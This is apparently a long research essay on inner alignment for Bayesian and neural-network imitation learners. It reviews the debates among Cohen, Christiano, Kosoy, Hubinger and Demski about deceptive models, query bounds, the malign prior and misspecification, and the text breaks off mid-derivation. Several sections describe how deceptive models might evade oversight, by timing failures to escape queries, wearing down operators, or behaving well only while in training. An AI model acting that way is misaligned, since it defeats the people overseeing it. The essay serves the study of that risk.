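Christiano's example has a deterministic demonstrator, which should make learning easy. There are N equally weighted models, of which one is correct, and N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. The learner doesn't know in advance which decision this is. On every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees with the demonstrator and the rest predict her action.

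With N = 4, and the third decision as the dangerous one, the predictions are:

| Decision | True model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | catastrophic | catastrophic | catastrophic |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |

The learner has only the models' predictions, not these labels. Three models predict one action and the fourth predicts another. The majority is right on decisions 1, 2 and 4 but catastrophically wrong on decision 3. Unless the learner risks acting on a wrong prediction, it has to query whenever the models disagree.

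Each query removes at least one model. Here the first removes A, the second B and the third C, so the learner can make the fourth decision without a query. If the dangerous decision came first, one query would remove all three. The average over the dangerous decision's four possible positions is 2.25 queries, and for large N it is about N/2. Since w is 1/N, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen pointed out that queries remove models, but he agreed with Christiano's conclusion and added that his own bound was worse.

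In the earlier example of 1,000 models that switch one after another, a learner could have followed the majority of the surviving models almost to the end. That strategy fails in Christiano's example, because following the majority on one decision is disastrous.

### How small the weight might be

Christiano guessed that w is probably less than 2^(−10¹⁴). If weights halve for every bit of program length, a weight of 2^(−10¹⁴) corresponds to a program of 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. At that weight, 1/w has about 30 trillion digits, but its base-2 logarithm is only 10¹⁴, which is why Christiano wanted an overhead that grows with the logarithm of 1/w.

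Abram Demski made a similar complaint in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He asked how many hypotheses a learner would need before one of them was an exact copy of his brain. Even if he had only 100 neurons with ten relevant configurations each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, and a learner that ran them all would need 10¹⁰⁰ times the processing power of a brain.

Cohen replied that nearly all of these candidates would be ruled out quickly. He thought it absurd that real models would fail one at a time. If the learner's first observation were the paragraph he was typing, he expected that at least half of the models that outweigh the true one would have predicted something else. Each such observation roughly doubles the true model's share, so the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of 1/w. The advice to let the demonstrator act alone at first relies on the same doubling.

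At one doubling per second, a weight of 2^(−10¹⁴) would take about three million years to approach 1. But a long passage of text can eliminate far more than half of the models at once, so the early phase could be much shorter.

It ends when the surviving models can all predict the demonstrator well. From then on, only deceptive models compete with the true one. Cohen argued that what matters at this stage is the true model's weight relative to that of the deceptive models, and that this ratio should be far larger than 2^(−10¹⁴).

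Christiano accepted that learning would be fast for a while. He objected that if safety depends mostly on this early phase, someone has to prove that it happens, and the existing theorems don't. Cohen agreed. He suspected that formalizing his claim would amount to restating it in mathematical notation and calling it "Assumption 2".

### An algorithm whose cost depends on deceptive models

Vanessa Kosoy, who had already used a similar method for learners that consult an advisor, sketched an algorithm that makes Cohen's reply more precise. She assumed that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator and all the models are deterministic. The algorithm needs two numbers:

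- δ is a lower limit on the true model's prior weight. The learner discards every model with less weight than this at the start.
- ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all deceptive models.

At each step, the learner considers the models that have made no mistakes so far. It adds up the prior weights of those that predict 0 to get p₀, and of those that predict 1 to get p₁. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries.

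When the learner acts alone, the margin of ε ensures that it takes the same action it would take using only the honest models. The deceptive models have at most ε of weight in total, so removing them could not reverse a lead larger than ε.

Let M be the total weight of the surviving models, which starts at no more than 1. The learner queries only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the larger of them is at most (M + ε)/2. The demonstrator's answer eliminates every model on one side, so the remaining weight is also at most (M + ε)/2. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε, and after log₂(1/ε) queries, M is at most 2ε.

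Each surviving model has a weight of at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left. Every further query eliminates at least one. The total is at most

log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

which Kosoy gave, without the constants, as log(1/ε) + ε/δ. The logarithm covers Cohen's early phase, and the ratio covers the deceptive models that survive it. With δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, for which 1/δ is about 1.1 trillion, the limits are:

| ε | ε/δ | Most queries |
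|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁵ | 32 | 99 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1,024 | 2,078 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | about 1 million | about 2.1 million |

In Christiano's example with N = 4, the wrong models have a combined weight of 3/4 and the true model has 1/4, so ε/δ is 3. The new algorithm does no better than the old one on this example. The example is hard because most of the prior weight is on models that will eventually predict a catastrophic action.

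Kosoy said that two of her safety assumptions are questionable. The first is that a predictor made only of honest models is safe, though she had noted earlier that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model. The second is that asking for help never does harm.

Demski thought the strongest objection to the approach was the danger of querying the demonstrator, because deceptive models can determine when the learner asks. They could, for example, make a self-driving car hand over control during an evasive maneuver. Cohen answered that a deceptive model can force only one query before the demonstrator's answer eliminates it. The timing of one query in a million steps conveys about 20 bits, and he doubted that 20 bits could do much damage. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel.

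Christiano accepted that Kosoy's sketch settles how many queries a Bayesian learner needs for a deterministic demonstrator. For random demonstrators he expected about (ε/δ)² queries, since a deceptive model could then shift its probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend easily to random demonstrators, because probabilities of error can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen when every probability is 0 or 1.

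### Whether deceptive models are simpler than honest ones

The remaining question was the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. A demonstrator who answered a trillion queries per second would need 40 billion years to answer that many.

Christiano argued that the ratio of prior weight between deceptive and honest models is extremely sensitive to program length. Suppose a good model of the demonstrator is a trillion bits long. If the shortest honest model needs 100 more bits than the shortest deceptive one, a difference of one part in ten billion, the deceptive model starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Christiano would have been surprised if the two lengths were closer than that.

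Cohen's best guess was that honest models are shorter than deceptive ones. A deceptive model has to work out what the demonstrator would do, and also when and how to depart from it. The part that predicts the demonstrator is itself an honest model, so it should be simpler than the whole. In the clerk example, π₃ consists of π₁ and an extra rule about the hundredth invoice.

Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer, when written out, than the whole program. For example, a few lines of code can generate a table with a trillion entries and then look up answers in it. The table is part of this program, but writing it out in full would take far more than a few lines. Similarly, the shortest model of a person might be a program that first works out what the person is like and then runs the resulting simulation. That simulation would be part of the program but could be much longer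 than the program itself.

Cohen could answer that an honest model could use the same shortcut. Christiano thought this was the real point in dispute. If every trick that shortens a deceptive model could also shorten an honest one, the simplest model that fits the data would be safe, and nobody would need an imitator that asks for help. Cohen said this was his main view, and he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

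Nobody in the discussion had a proof or a measurement. Demski wrote that the problem is hard because there is no known lower limit on the complexity of deceptive models, and he gave several reasons to doubt that such a limit exists. A model that predicts people already has to represent goals and planning, so a deceptive model may get these without added complexity. It may also be possible to make any program deceptive by inserting a short piece of code. In that case honest and deceptive programs would have similar lengths, and no one could be confident that the honest one was shorter.

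Under the second reason, each deceptive copy starts with less weight than the original, but there may be a great many copies, which suggests a ratio that is large but perhaps manageable. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ requires either deceptive models that are much shorter than any honest one or an enormous number of deceptive models.

### Agents inside simple programs

In a 2016 post, Christiano gave a reason to expect shorter deceptive models. The post is about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computer programs and favors short ones. A later essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument with further examples.

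Some very short programs describe a simple universe and run it for a long time. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe. They could work out that learners elsewhere use a simplicity prior to make decisions, and that such a learner might use their universe as one of its hypotheses. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions until an important decision came up, and a false one when it did. The learner could give this program substantial weight because it is short and its earlier predictions were accurate.

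The true model of the demonstrator must also include a description of a universe and rules, known as bridge rules, that pick out which part of that universe the data come from. These rules can be long. The beings have an advantage because they would only try to influence important decisions, which narrows down where the data could come from and saves bits.

Kosoy accepted this point and proposed a different prior. It draws a program from the universal prior and passes the output through a randomly chosen simple machine, which can have a very large number of states. The machine serves as the bridge rules. Because this prior leaves every hypothesis ample room for long bridge rules, a hypothesis with shorter ones should no longer gain much prior weight. She thought it should be possible to prove this but had not done so.

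Christiano was wary of attempts to write down the right prior, since an adversary could exploit any remaining flaw. He preferred a learner that could notice the same flaws as the beings inside its hypotheses. Kosoy thought that many flaws would be harmless. If a prior is biased towards one kind of universe, the beings who evolve there will tend to share the bias and to target universes like their own, so the bias should raise or lower ε and δ together.

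Cohen also asked whether the argument that a deceptive model can outweigh the true one would equally show that a second deceptive model can outweigh the first, and so on without end. Christiano saw no reason for the pattern to repeat, because the first deceptive model outweighs the true one by replacing a poor prior with a better one, and that improvement is available only once.

Penalizing slow programs lowers the prior weight of simulated universes, which take a lot of computation to run. The speed prior does this by treating a doubling of the running time like one extra bit of length. Demski doubted that this penalty would be enough. A human brain uses roughly the same processing power for each successive action, so a limit that excluded human-like agents would also exclude models of the demonstrator. A deceptive program could also spread a slow calculation over the whole time it is in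 use. The class of linear-time programs that Cohen and colleagues suggest therefore excludes many simulated universes without excluding agents.

### When deceptive models would fail

A large ratio of deceptive to true prior weight requires many queries only if the deceptive models fail at different times. Cohen noted that a single model with a thousand times the true model's weight takes only one query to eliminate. Christiano answered that if one deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there must be about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, because extra bits can be added to the first. These variants require more queries only if the extra bits change when they fail, because variants that behave identically are all eliminated by the same query.

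Cohen expected many failures to coincide, because some moments are much better than others for doing damage and agents with quite different goals would tend to pick the same ones. A query at such a moment would eliminate a large share of the deceptive models at once, and the fast early phase would continue.

Christiano thought that competent deceptive models would avoid the popular moments, because the learner would be almost certain to query then. Suppose the operators will answer a billion queries and there are two billion such models. At some of the two billion best opportunities for harm, the chance of a query must be at most one half. A model that chose one of those could expect to do at least half the damage that the least damaging opportunity on the list allows. Christiano acknowledged that this argument was not fully formal.

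Cohen replied that disagreement triggers the queries, so a low enough α would ensure a query at every opportunity the agents might exploit. The agents could succeed only if the operators grew tired of answering and raised α. Each early failure would help to tire the operators, but the agent that failed would gain nothing from it, so Cohen doubted that any agent would make an early attempt.

Evan Hubinger commented that the other models might coordinate, imitating the demonstrator perfectly until the true model dropped out of the top set and then failing together. But perfect imitation can't push the true model out, because the ratio between its weight and theirs stays the same. Cohen answered that the true model would never drop out if α were low enough, and would drop out early if α were too high.

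### Choosing α

Koen Holtman's earlier example of 10 billion equally weighted models becomes safe once α is below 10⁻¹⁰. But at α = 10⁻¹¹, Theorem 2 gives only a 90 per cent guarantee in general. At α = 10⁻¹³ the guarantee rises to 99.9 per cent, but with two actions the limit on queries in Theorem 1 is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. With α this low, the imitator also has to compute the predictions of up to 10 billion models at every step.

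Holtman saw one other solution, a prior that gives the true model more weight than the deceptive ones. He doubted that a preference for short programs would achieve this, because each deceptive model in his example pursues a different reward function, and many reward functions have shorter descriptions than whatever the demonstrator is pursuing. He was somewhat more hopeful about narrow tasks, such as making paperclips the way a human does.

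α is in one respect easier to set than the parameters of other cautious learners because, as Cohen stressed, it depends only on a guess about w. The operators don't have to know which disasters are possible or how likely the demonstrator is to cause each one, whereas Kosoy's earlier algorithms needed limits on how often the advisor acts unsafely.

After a period in which the demonstrator acts alone, the relevant weight is the true model's share of the posterior, and δ/ε is a rough estimate of it. If Christiano's figure of 2¹⁰⁰ is right, that share is about 10⁻³⁰. Setting α a hundred times lower than the share, again with two actions, makes the limit in Theorem 1 about 10¹²⁸. If Cohen is right that honest models are at least as simple as deceptive ones, and if there are not too many deceptive models, the share could be large enough to allow an α that is practical for real operators.

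The imitator's record can't show which of them is right. As long as the deceptive models imitate the demonstrator perfectly, the imitator rarely queries, whether or not the true model is in the top set. So the record looks the same with an α that is far too high as with a safe one, until a deceptive model first deviates from the demonstrator.

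## The case that gradient descent does not inherit the guarantee

Both sides of the dispute over prior weight assume a learner that keeps every model and updates all the weights exactly. Nobody knows how to run such a learner on a task as complex as imitating a person. Engineers instead train neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random parameters, measures the network's error in predicting the data, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. At any moment the parameters have only one setting, so the learner has only one model.

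Evan Hubinger argued in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that this removes the protection. He had at first objected that the post assumed the problem away, because he thought the perfect Bayesian in the theorems represented the finished network rather than the training process. He dropped that objection and later called the work progress. His remaining objection is harder to answer because he accepts everything the theorems prove.

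### One model and no veto

In the imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed, the true model can in effect block actions as long as it stays in the top set, even if every other model in the set is deceptive.

Gradient descent is a local search that repeatedly moves from one setting of the parameters to a slightly better one nearby. It returns a single model, the one that was easiest to reach among those that predict well. Hubinger compared this model to a MAP model under a prior that favors simplicity. Because only one model remains, there is no second set of predictions that could differ from its own.

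If we swap two of the prior weights in the earlier clerk example, so that π₃, which wires money to a stranger from the hundredth invoice onwards, starts at 0.5 and the true model π₁ starts at 0.2, realizability still holds. After 99 invoices, π₃ outweighs π₁ by 5 to 2, so a learner that keeps only the MAP model is certain to make the transfer. The pessimistic imitator with α = 0.05 has both models in its top set, so it asks the clerk. Both learners have the same hypothesis class, prior and data. Hubinger called it "cold comfort" that a correct model is present when the search doesn't find it.

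Paul Christiano didn't expect faster computers to help. Exact Bayesian inference takes so much compute that, with practically any amount available, a developer would get better predictions by using it for gradient descent. He also thought that searching for a network resembled searching for a MAP model, and that efficient algorithms would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. An imitator that had to run all the serious candidates would need ε/δ times as much compute for each prediction, where ε/δ is the ratio of the prior weight on deceptive hypotheses to the prior weight on the true one. He feared this ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰.

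### Whether a capable search would find the honest model anyway

Cohen thought Hubinger was underrating search. He imagined a reasoner that was as intelligent as an exact Bayesian but saved effort by never generating obviously wrong hypotheses. Its posterior would be roughly the same, so it should be about as safe. If it overlooked plausible hypotheses, it would also be noticeably less intelligent. He expected any system worth calling generally intelligent to consider every model a human could think of, and he doubted that a system that settled for the first adequate model could do science at a human level.

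Hubinger answered that a search process and what it finds can have very different abilities. Evolution, for example, produced people who can make predictions, even though it can't make them itself. Gradient descent might likewise be too weak to do science but strong enough to find a network that can.

Cohen then suggested that such a network could weigh many models of the world each time it was run. That may well be true, but it doesn't restore the veto. In the theorems, a fixed rule outside the models decides how to combine them, and it ensures that the true model affects the result. In a trained network, gradient descent produces the combining rule, and no theorem establishes how that rule treats an honest hypothesis that is in the minority.

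### Agreement among networks

A natural repair is to train several networks and let the imitator act only when they agree. Vlad Mikulik objected that even if engineers trained a large ensemble and treated its members as samples from the posterior, all the members would share the biases of neural networks and of the data. They might therefore share errors too, and none of them might represent anything like the demonstrator, though he would still feel safer with an ensemble than with a single network. Cohen replied to this objection that he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

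Abram Demski put numbers on a related point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. If each training run had a 10 per cent chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs would give a high chance that the ensemble contained one. If the chance per run were 0.01 per cent, he thought it would take something like 10,000. The arithmetic works only if the runs are independent:

| Chance that one run is safe | Runs | Chance of at least one safe model, if runs are independent | The same chance, if all runs succeed or fail together |
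|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 10% | 44 | 99% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 99% | 0.01% |

Demski believed the last column is close to the truth, because uncertainty about whether a training method is safe is mostly about the method and not the luck of one run. Hubinger also thought that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger.

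The theorems rely on the true model being in the top set, so they don't require the models to be independent. An ensemble comes with no guarantee that any member is correct, so its safety depends on the members not all going wrong in the same way. This new assumption replaces realizability, and how far real networks satisfy it is an empirical question.

### Kosoy's defence of learning algorithms

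Vanessa Kosoy thought Hubinger's original complaint was "completely unfair". She argued that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that solving it there is a real contribution. She considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of neural networks a separate and wider problem, and said researchers outside AI safety were already making progress on it. Hubinger replied that most of the danger lies in that wider problem, whatever it is called.

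She also denied that Bayesian inference and gradient descent are sharply different. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it has good sample complexity relative to some rich prior. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs before its error is small. Hubinger granted that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he saw no reason for it to inherit the error bounds.

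I think Hubinger is right here, at least on sample complexity alone. A limit on the number of examples limits total or average error, but a deceptive model makes only one error. Even the MAP model has a finite bound on its total error, and it still makes the transfer in the clerk example. Kosoy did not claim otherwise. She said that someone would have to prove the bound for a given algorithm and then modify the algorithm to abstain when its confidence is low, and that neither step is trivial.

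For the second step she had several ideas:

- Train many networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training, to get something like the top models of a posterior.
- Measure confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of extremely wide networks for which the Bayesian calculation is tractable.
- For each prediction, train a rival network to predict the opposite, and see how much harder it is to train or how much larger its parameters have to be.

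Training many networks and checking where they disagree can fail because the networks may share the same errors. A more interesting proposal is to train a rival network to disagree with the imitator while still fitting all the past data. If the rival is nearly as easy to train as the imitator, the data don't determine which prediction is right, and the imitator should ask the demonstrator. This works only if ease of training tracks posterior weight, which nobody in the discussion showed.

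### Training a network to abstain

Her most developed proposal was to make abstention the thing that the network learns. The developers write down a prior over environments, sample a great many artificial ones from it, and train a single network to predict what happens in each. In an artificial environment they know the true probabilities, so they can score the network against them. Abstaining earns zero. A prediction earns

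1 − (1 − c) · max [ (p + d) / (q + d) ]

where p is the probability that the network gives an outcome, q is the true probability, the maximum runs over all outcomes, and c and d are small positive numbers. A perfect prediction earns c. The score turns negative as soon as the network overstates some outcome by much, and it becomes very bad if the network gives real probability to something that can't happen. This is the error that KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator hardly registers. Kosoy expected that the formula was not quite right but that something like it might work.

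Suppose the developers in the clerk example sample artificial clerks with the swapped weights, and take c = 0.1 and d = 0.01. Of the clerks whose first 99 invoices fit both π₁ and π₃, five in seven go on to make the transfer. A network that confidently predicts the transfer scores 0.1 when the clerk makes it and about −90 when the clerk doesn't, an average of roughly −26. Predicting no transfer does even worse, and so does predicting a probability in between. The best policy is to abstain, as the pessimistic imitator does.

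Hubinger objected that training a network on a score doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue that score. Cohen agreed that such training could produce a deceptive model that makes one well-timed error. Kosoy answered that developers can measure the result by comparing the network's score with the theoretical optimum and with the score for always abstaining. They can then run the network in n new artificial environments, each for as long as they intend to use it in reality. If the real environment is another draw from the same prior, the chance that the network passes all n tests and then fails is at most about 1/n. Reducing that chance to one in a million for ten years of use would take ten million simulated years. That is a lot, but she pointed out that the required time doesn't grow exponentially.

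Hubinger accepted this for failures that occur at random, but he worried about a network that fails only once it is no longer in training, since no number of tests in training would reveal the problem. He believed that any network competent enough to be useful could tell whether it was in training. He also doubted that training on artificial environments could produce a competitive system, and expected that developers would then train it on real data, which would outweigh whatever it had learned before.

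Kosoy and Hubinger both argued from complexity. Kosoy argued that if a predictor contains an agent that lies, the agent knows that its prediction is false. The predictor therefore already contains the information needed to abstain, and a training process strong enough to produce the liar should be strong enough to produce a predictor that uses this information honestly. Hubinger compared two agents that differ only in their goals. An agent with almost any goal could behave well in training as a means to that goal, while an honest agent must have the right goal built in, and that goal is probably long and complicated. Kosoy replied that the goal in her proposal is a one-line formula. I think this is a fair answer for her proposal, but not for training a network to do everything that people want.

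### Does the objection reduce to realizability?

Hubinger's remaining claim was that the network could tell training from deployment. Kosoy argued that making this claim means denying realizability. In a Bayesian setting, she said, realizability amounts to being able to pretend that the true environment was sampled from the prior. The training environments are sampled from the same prior, so nothing separates deployment from training, and anyone who thinks something does must think the prior is wrong. In that case, the weak point of Cohen's theorem is its assumption of realizability, not the gap between Bayesian inference and deep learning.

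Hubinger said at first that he couldn't see how realizability was relevant, since a positive prior weight on the truth doesn't help if a deceptive model has more weight. After Kosoy explained what she meant by realizability, he agreed that, under her definition, "that's where the difficulty is". The exchange ended with him adding that he would seriously question whether such an assumption applies in practice.

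The reduction works for Kosoy's proposal, but only with a much stronger assumption than the one in the theorems. "Pretend that the truth was sampled from the prior" is a statement about averages. If the real environment has prior weight v, a network could always fail there, behave perfectly in all others, and have an average failure rate of only v. The limit on the chance of passing the tests and then failing therefore rises from 1/n to 1/(nv) for the real environment. If v is one in a trillion, lowering this limit to 1 per cent takes 10¹⁴ artificial environments. Cohen's imitator also needs more queries when the true demonstrator has little prior weight, though simulated environments are cheaper than human answers.

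Kosoy's argument also requires the network's whole input to look like a draw from the prior, including the observations and not just the demonstrator's actions. Cohen's defence of realizability, that an imitator only has to model one person, therefore does not apply here. Later evidence also makes Hubinger's premise harder to dismiss. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites recent work in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated, or possibly even trained.

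The reduction fails as a claim about ordinary training. In the clerk example with swapped weights, the true model has a prior weight of 0.2, so realizability holds. The learner that keeps one model still wires the money, because it discarded a hypothesis that the data had not refuted. Someone could therefore fully accept Cohen's realizability assumption and still refuse to apply the theorem to a network trained in the usual way on records of a real person.

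### The view that a dangerous imitator would be a bad imitator

Cohen and Hutter's paper on existential safety, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, makes a different argument, which doesn't rely on extending the theorem to neural networks. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this. They say that anyone who claims otherwise should have to establish every step carefully.

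One objection is that history can't show what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else, because nobody has had it. This objection is weaker against the part about extinction, since even tyrants usually want people to rule.

A more serious difficulty is that a deceptive model is an excellent imitation on all the data anyone has collected, and becomes a bad one that is easy to detect only when it may be too late. So the simple argument needs a separate reason to think that training won't produce deceptive models.

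Cohen and Hutter argue against the deceptive alignment argument, which they trace to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors. As they restate it, a network might contain a "subagent" with its own goals. The subagent makes the network imitate well during training so that training doesn't change the subagent's parameters, then pursues its goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learners, not imitators. They report that Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

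Their first reply is that the subagent would have to see itself as part of a program on a computer on Earth, whose later outputs will change the world, and they see little reason for that belief to arise. Training favors a subagent only for helping the network predict, and for that it only needs to model the computation up to the point where the prediction comes out. In training it has never observed one of its choices affecting anything beyond that point, so this simpler model fits all of its experience.

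They also doubt that the subagent could survive training. Some part of the network, which they call the subimitator, has to work out what the human would do. During training, the subagent's only job is to approve the subimitator's output, which is trivial. They therefore expect gradient descent to replace the subagent with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use. The subagent couldn't prevent this, because it can in effect only approve or not, and that isn't enough control to steer the updates to a huge number of parameters.

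They expect the same thing to happen more slowly if the two parts share parameters. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If the engineers stop training it on recordings, it will gradually get worse at naming artists as training adapts the shared parameters to pictures.

They call this "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the design of the network, and they don't know what future designs will be. The argument also needs the network to have room for improvement, or the training to penalize complexity. Gradient descent changes parameters only when a change would reduce the measured error, so once a network predicts as well as it can, the average update is zero for every parameter, including those of a useless subagent. Real training usually meets at least one of these conditions, so the argument has some force,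 but it describes a tendency and gives no bound.

It also covers only deceptive models that contain an agent. The model π₃ has no beliefs or goals, just a rule about the hundredth invoice. In reply to David Krueger, Cohen and Hutter argue that models like this are needlessly cumbersome because they predict human behavior in most contexts and something else in a few special ones. This is Cohen's old view that honest models are simpler than deceptive ones, which Christiano disputed and nobody has proved.

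They conclude that regulators can treat imitation learners more lightly than systems trained to plan over the long term. Few of today's leading products would qualify for the lighter treatment. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2025 that all cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners, which their developers keep close to a purely predictive model but do not train by imitation alone.

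## What a Bayesian imitator does when no hypothesis matches the demonstrator

Hubinger's doubts about realizability matter for the theorems as well as for neural networks. The bounds in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* guarantee nothing under misspecification, which is when no model in the hypothesis class equals the demonstrator. A misspecified Bayesian learner still predicts almost as well as the best model it has, but it can also become certain of a wrong model and stop querying the demonstrator.

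### Whether a human can be in the class

Cohen's main argument for realizability is that a computer can be larger than the one person it has to model. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he added that, in theory, size would not be an obstacle even if the learner had to model the whole world, including itself. As long as the computer's walls keep its interior separate from the world outside, a model of that outside world predicts the learner's observations as well as a model of everything, so a Bayesian can treat either model as true.

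The class can also be very large, but an imitator that used all computer programs couldn't run, because some programs never produce an answer and no general method can identify them. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using only linear-time programs, which excludes any demonstrator whose behavior takes more computation to reproduce. They also see no clear grounds for choosing one programming language over another, although the choice affects program lengths and therefore the true model's prior weight.

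Even the class of all programs leaves out most random policies, because programs can be listed one after another and the probabilities between 0 and 1 can't. There may be no program that computes the exact probability that a clerk holds an invoice. Programs can approximate it to any precision, but each extra binary digit adds about one bit to the program and so roughly halves its prior weight.

People also react to the machine that imitates them. The theorems allow for some of this, because the history records who took each action and a policy can depend on all of it. A clerk who gets careless after the imitator has handled ten invoices in a row violates the fairness condition, but her policy can still be in the class.

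A clerk who can see the imitator's forecasts is a harder case. Suppose there are two actions and every model is deterministic. The clerk checks which action most of the posterior weight predicts and does the other one, so each of her actions eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. No model in the class can always match her, because a model that did would eventually hold more than half of the remaining weight, and she would then do the opposite of what it predicted. With 1,000 equally weighted models, she rules out all of them within ten steps, after which Bayes' rule can no longer be applied.

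Few clerks would act this way, but people do change their behavior when they learn what a tool predicts they will do. In the comments on Cohen's post, Koen Holtman made the related point that even when the demonstrator's policy is fixed, her actions also depend on how the engineers built the imitator.

The argument from size is even weaker if the demonstrator is not just a person. A commenter pointed out that if engineers train imitators in rounds, with earlier imitators assisting the person, the combined system eventually becomes too complex to simulate exactly, even if the person alone is not.

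Cohen and colleagues call the realizability assumption "infeasible" in many contexts. They thought a class that contains a close approximation to the demonstrator might yield interesting results, but did not cover that case in their paper.

### The bound that survives

The dominance property behind the log(1/w) bound holds for every model π in the class, right or wrong, so it needs no assumption about the demonstrator. In logarithms,

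−ln ξ(a₁…aₙ) ≤ −ln π(a₁…aₙ) + ln [ 1 / w(π) ]

The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss, and the first term on the right is π's total logarithmic loss. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 6.9 nats higher than the best model's. This bound holds for every sequence of actions, even one chosen by an adversary.

Even the best model may not match the demonstrator closely enough. Let d be the KL divergence per step from the demonstrator to some model π. The mixture's total expected divergence over n steps is then at most nd + ln(1/w(π)). Unless d is zero, this bound grows without limit as n increases.

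A small d doesn't help for long. A model that gives even odds to a choice the demonstrator makes 52.2 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.001 nats per step, and few models of a person would be that accurate. For a prior weight of 1/1000, the bounds are:

| Steps | Bound if the model is exactly right | Bound if d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 107 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.9 | 10,007 |

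Suppose the demonstrator is certain to take some action and the mixture gives it a probability of only 1 per cent. The mixture's log loss on that step is 4.6 nats. Over ten million steps, a mixture that predicted perfectly the rest of the time could make this error more than 2,000 times and stay within the bound, and any of those errors could be a disaster.

### An imitator that stops asking

The bound that still holds applies to prediction. The pessimistic imitator was supposed to protect against bad predictions by asking for help. A small example shows how this safeguard fails when every model is wrong.

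The demonstrator always takes action A on odd-numbered steps and action B on even-numbered ones. The hypothesis class contains nine hypotheses with equal prior weight. Under each, the demonstrator takes A with a fixed probability, independently at every step, and these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. None of the hypotheses can represent a demonstrator who alternates.

The demonstrator acts alone for the first 1,000 steps and takes each action 500 times. The fair coin gives this record a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰. The 0.4 coin gives it (0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰⁰, so the fair coin gains on it by a factor of 0.25/0.24 for every pair of actions. With α = 10⁻⁶, an imitator that took over at various points would behave as follows:

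| Demonstrations so far | Weight of the fair coin relative to the 0.4 coin | Coins in the top set | Query probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 27,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 730 million | 0.5 only | 0 |

After 1,000 demonstrations, only the fair coin is left in the top set. The imitator queries only when models in that set disagree, so it never queries. It chooses A or B at random at every step and gets half of its actions wrong. It has about one chance in a million of matching the demonstrator for twenty steps in a row.

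The mistake is also permanent, because the imitator's posterior doesn't change without queries. A smaller α only delays the mistake. With α = 10⁻¹², the 0.4 coin stays in the top set for about 1,350 demonstrations instead of about 680.

An imitator with the true policy in its top set never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Here, without the true policy, the imitator takes such an action on half of its steps on average. Disagreement among the models measures only how uncertain the imitator is about which model is best, not whether any of them is right.

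Adding one model that alternates would fix the problem in this example. Even with a prior weight of one in a billion, that model would overtake the fair coin after 27 demonstrations. But the designer has to include it in advance, and the imitator's query record would not show that it was missing.

### A demonstrator who is almost in the class

The coins are a very poor model of someone who alternates. A good model of a person might be only slightly wrong, in which case part of Theorem 2, which keeps the true policy in the top set, still holds. The following bound is new and unpublished, and its derivation reuses Cohen and colleagues' proof.

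Suppose that some model π̂ in the class gives every action of the demonstrator at least e^(−κ) times its true probability, after any history. For κ = 0.001, this means at least 99.9 per cent of the true probability. Let w now be the prior weight of π̂, and follow the reciprocal of its posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. When the demonstrator takes an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the reciprocal by ξ(a)/π̂(a). This factor is at most e^κ · ξ(a)/π*(a), so its average over her possible actions is at most

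Σ π*(a) · e^κ · ξ(a)/π*(a) = e^κ · Σ ξ(a) ≤ e^κ

If π̂ were exactly right, the reciprocal would never rise on average. Now it can rise by a factor of e^κ per query. Dividing by that growth gives a quantity that doesn't rise on average, and the argument about the gambler then applies to it. For π̂ to leave the top set within n queries, the reciprocal has to reach 1/α, so

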